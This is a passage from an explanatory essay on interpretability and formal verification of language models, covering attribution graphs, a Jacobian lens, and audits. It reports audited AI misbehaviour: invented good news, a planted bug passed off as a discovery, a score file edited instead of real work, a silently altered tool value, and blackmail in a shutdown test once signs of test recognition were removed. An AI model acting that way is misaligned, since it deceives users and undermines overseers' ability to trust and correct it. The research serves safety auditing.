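The researchers tested the graphs by changing features in the original model. One feature's influence on another in the graph predicted the effect of removing the first feature fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. They also compared the effects of the same changes in the original model and the corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew significantly over further layers.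 Larger dictionaries increased the errors in the size of the effects.

In these tests, Lindsey and colleagues overwrite MLP outputs across a range of layers, and the model does not recompute them within that range. They acknowledge that effects on features there match the graph by construction, so they put more weight on changes in the model's answers, such as the switch to Sacramento.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for making attribution graphs of models whose weights are public, so outsiders can test the method even though they can't inspect Claude.

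### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, do not try to trace every step. They look for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change at one layer would affect the final residual stream at the same and later positions. The researchers average this effect over 1,000 texts and get one matrix J for each layer. They then convert an activation into a ranked list of words with the model's own unembedding step:

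word scores = softmax(unembedding × norm(J × activation))

Averaging separates the model's general tendency to produce a word from how it uses an activation in one text.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens finds "spider" in the middle layers of the network, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, and the answer changed to match the swap in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

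Sutter and colleagues showed that a trained linear map can pass swap tests with a variable the model does not use. That concern is weaker here, because nobody trained the lens to pass the test. The researchers also checked whether the "ant" direction might contain a little of the answer "6". Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model uses the concept to work out the answer.

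These directions account for at most 10% of the variation in activations but have a disproportionate effect. In another test, the researchers located each intermediate concept without the lens and split its representation into a part made from lens directions and a remainder. Swapping the lens part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. The remainder's success rate fell to 6% when the researchers also stopped it from acting through the lens directions.

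Gurnee and colleagues compare the lens directions to a "global workspace", a proposed system in the brain that makes a few thoughts available for speech and reasoning. Suppressing the most active directions reduced accuracy on the two-step questions to near zero at the strongest setting, but hardly affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice tests. Checking these directions alone would therefore miss most of the model's ordinary processing.

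### Internal evidence in safety audits

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it will deceive users or break rules, and publish some of the results in a report called a system card. A case in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 shows what internal evidence can add. When the model searched for recent interpretability research, the auditors returned fake results saying that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model did not mention these results and made up good news instead.

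When Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to the search results, the top words included "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The model seems to have treated the results as a prompt injection, which is text planted to manipulate it, although its output alone looks like an attempt to hide bad news. The researchers read the model's internal state without intervening on it, so this does not establish that the suspicion caused the omission, and it does not excuse the invented news.

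Other cases come from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one, the model failed to find a bug in some software, so it inserted one and presented it as a discovery. The readout included "panic" when the model changed its plan, and "fake" as it wrote the word "add", before its own text mentioned any deception. In another, the model edited a score file instead of improving the system that the score measured, and the readout included "manipulation".

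A more systematic experiment used a fictional scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 71% of them it wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. The researchers then removed directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". After this change, the model explicitly called the scenario a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 runs, or 7%. It still refused in most runs, usually on ethical grounds. The ordinary test therefore did not reveal a tendency that appeared when the model was less likely to recognize that it was being tested.

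An audit that finds nothing suspicious is weaker evidence than one that finds something. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that their lens can read all misaligned reasoning, and they warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the directions it reads.

### What the published results establish

None of these results is a proof of what a language model does on all inputs. The main ones are:

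| Result | Kind of evidence | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| No feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step | proof | any weights, but only a single feature |
| The corrected replacement gives the model's exact output | true by construction | one prompt |
| The uncorrected replacement picks the same token 50% of the time | test | sampled prompts on an 18-layer model |
| Swapping an intermediate concept changes the answer as predicted in 54% to 70% of trials | test | 50 two-step questions |
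| Removing signs of test recognition leads to blackmail in 7% of runs | test | six versions of one scenario |
| Dallas and Austin, planned rhymes, 36 + 59 | case studies with interventions | chosen prompts |
| "Fake" and "manipulation" in the audit of Opus 4.6 | case studies | chosen transcripts |

Compiler checking requires four things, and a language model supplies one of them. The model's weights and operations define exactly what the "compiled code" does, apart from rounding. The other three are incomplete or missing: the relation between activations and their meanings, the separate steps, and the specification.

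### A relation that holds only sometimes

A compiler proof needs a relation between states that holds throughout every run it covers. Feature names don't provide such a relation, even in simple cases. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature that was active on all of them. Several features looked like "say 'during'", but each covered only some contexts. They also thought a feature detected any sum ending in 5 when it actually detected "a 6 plus a 9", and they discovered the error only because they could plot every case for addition.

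A subtler problem is that the lens can correctly show a representation that the model uses only for some tasks. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French" while the model processed a question about it. The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens's readout in all three cases.

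CompCert's relation also ignores some values, but the compiler's analysis identifies exactly which ones. For language models, no comparable rule predicts when a representation will matter. Gurnee and colleagues call the unaffected tasks "automatic", but say it isn't always obvious in advance which tasks these are.

### Steps that do not separate

In CompCert, someone can check one compiler pass without knowing anything about the next, but an attribution graph doesn't divide a model's computation as cleanly. For the prompt "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", using a transcoder for each layer gives a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while a cross-layer transcoder collapses them into features at the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read, but if the model needs the later layers to strengthen the signal, an arrow in the graph does not match a step in the model.

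The error terms are a further obstacle because they have no inputs in the graph. There is no way to tell how they would change on another prompt, so a check of one prompt does not carry over to the next.

A more general description would use the weights between features, which are the same for every prompt. However, many features that are never active together still have large weights between them because so many features are packed into the same space. Ameisen and colleagues filter out these weights by measuring which features are active together on real text. This makes the connections much easier to interpret, but it can discard connections that could matter for a safety check. When one feature suppresses another, for example, the two are rarely active together, so the filter can remove the connection between them.

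Individual cases can look much more orderly. When Claude Opus 4.5 is given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 reach the top of the lens's ranking at successively later layers, and patching experiments confirmed the order. The intermediate values are clear in this case because arithmetic defines them.

### No agreed meaning of "honest"

Even with a perfect relation and separate steps, someone would have to specify what the model should compute. Suppose it must be honest. In one case from the Opus 4.6 audit, a software tool returned a wrong value, and the model replaced it with the right one without telling the user. This is honest if the word means that every number the model reports must be correct, but not if it means, as it also reasonably could, that the model must disclose any departure from its tools' output.

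An internal signal is not conclusive evidence of dishonesty. In the same case, "hiding" appeared in the readout before the tool had returned the wrong value. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to the model's instructions, which had described the tool calls as private. A rule that treated "hiding" as dishonesty would have flagged the model before it had done anything wrong.

Concepts related to honesty can still affect behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when interrupted and asked for them. When they then tested it without asking for reflections, its average dishonesty score in reports about invented software bugs was 0.07, down from 0.25 before the training. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, while the same removal left the untrained model's score at 0.25. This is good evidence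 that the new internal concepts caused most of the improvement.

But the score depends on how its designers chose to define honesty. Another language model assigned it, giving 0 if the tested model openly admitted the invention and 1 if it presented the invention as real. In a second test, the tested model had secret instructions to mislead the user. It scored 0 only if it refused to follow them and told the user about them, and 0.5 if it neither followed nor revealed them. These rules work well enough to compare two models on a set of examples, but they do not define honesty for every conversation, as a proof would require.

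*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats specification as a research area separate from building a system and verifying it. This area includes finding loopholes in specifications and balancing people's competing preferences. Better interpretability tools would not resolve a disagreement about which preferences should count.

### Proofs about actions instead of networks

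Tegmark and Omohundro consider the inner workings of language models "far too messy" for easy formal verification and suggest proving things about a system's actions instead. An AI system would have to supply a proof that each action it recommends is safe, and secure hardware would block any action without one. A DNA synthesis machine, for example, would make a molecule only after checking such a proof, so nobody would need to understand or trust the network that proposed the molecule.

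David Dalrymple and colleagues developed a broader version of this idea in 2024 under the name Guaranteed Safe AI. It combines a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to that model. The Singapore Consensus includes world models with formal guarantees among its research priorities, alongside formal verification and mechanistic interpretability.

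Critics such as Andrew Dickson object that for many important dangers nobody has an adequate model of the physical world. A proof could establish that a DNA order matches nothing on a list of known pathogens, but proving that a new molecule is harmless would require an accurate model of what it does in a human body, which better theorem provers can't supply. The gap in CompCert's definition of the assembly language supports the objection, because it arose even though processors are far simpler and better documented than bodies.

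The objection has less force when the whole system is digital, as in Tegmark and Omohundro's example of keeping intruders out of a computer. Proofs about such systems could limit what a language model can do, but they would not show whether its advice is honest.

### Full understanding or partial evidence

Other researchers still want to understand the network itself. Lindsey and colleagues aim to reverse engineer how models work, so as to assess whether they are fit for their purpose. Ameisen and colleagues think progress could come from gradual improvements or from a radically different way of dividing up the computation. In their experiments, larger dictionaries reconstructed activations more accurately and had more interpretable features, but the features were also narrower, and the predicted effects of interventions were no more faithful. Adding features alone therefore seems unlikely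 to lead to a complete account.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a good explanation should also predict new observations and help with practical tasks. An explanation can do both without being complete. Neel Nanda argued in 2025 that interpretability is unlikely to detect deceptive models reliably on its own, and that developers should use it as one imperfect source of evidence alongside others. The blackmail experiment fits this view, because the behavioural test found no blackmail, the intervention revealed some, and neither result shows how often blackmail would occur in real use.

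This difference matters for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If "manipulation" appears in the readout while a model edits a score file, auditors have a reason to check the file. If no such word appears, they can't conclude that the model is safe without separate evidence that the lens would have detected the problem.
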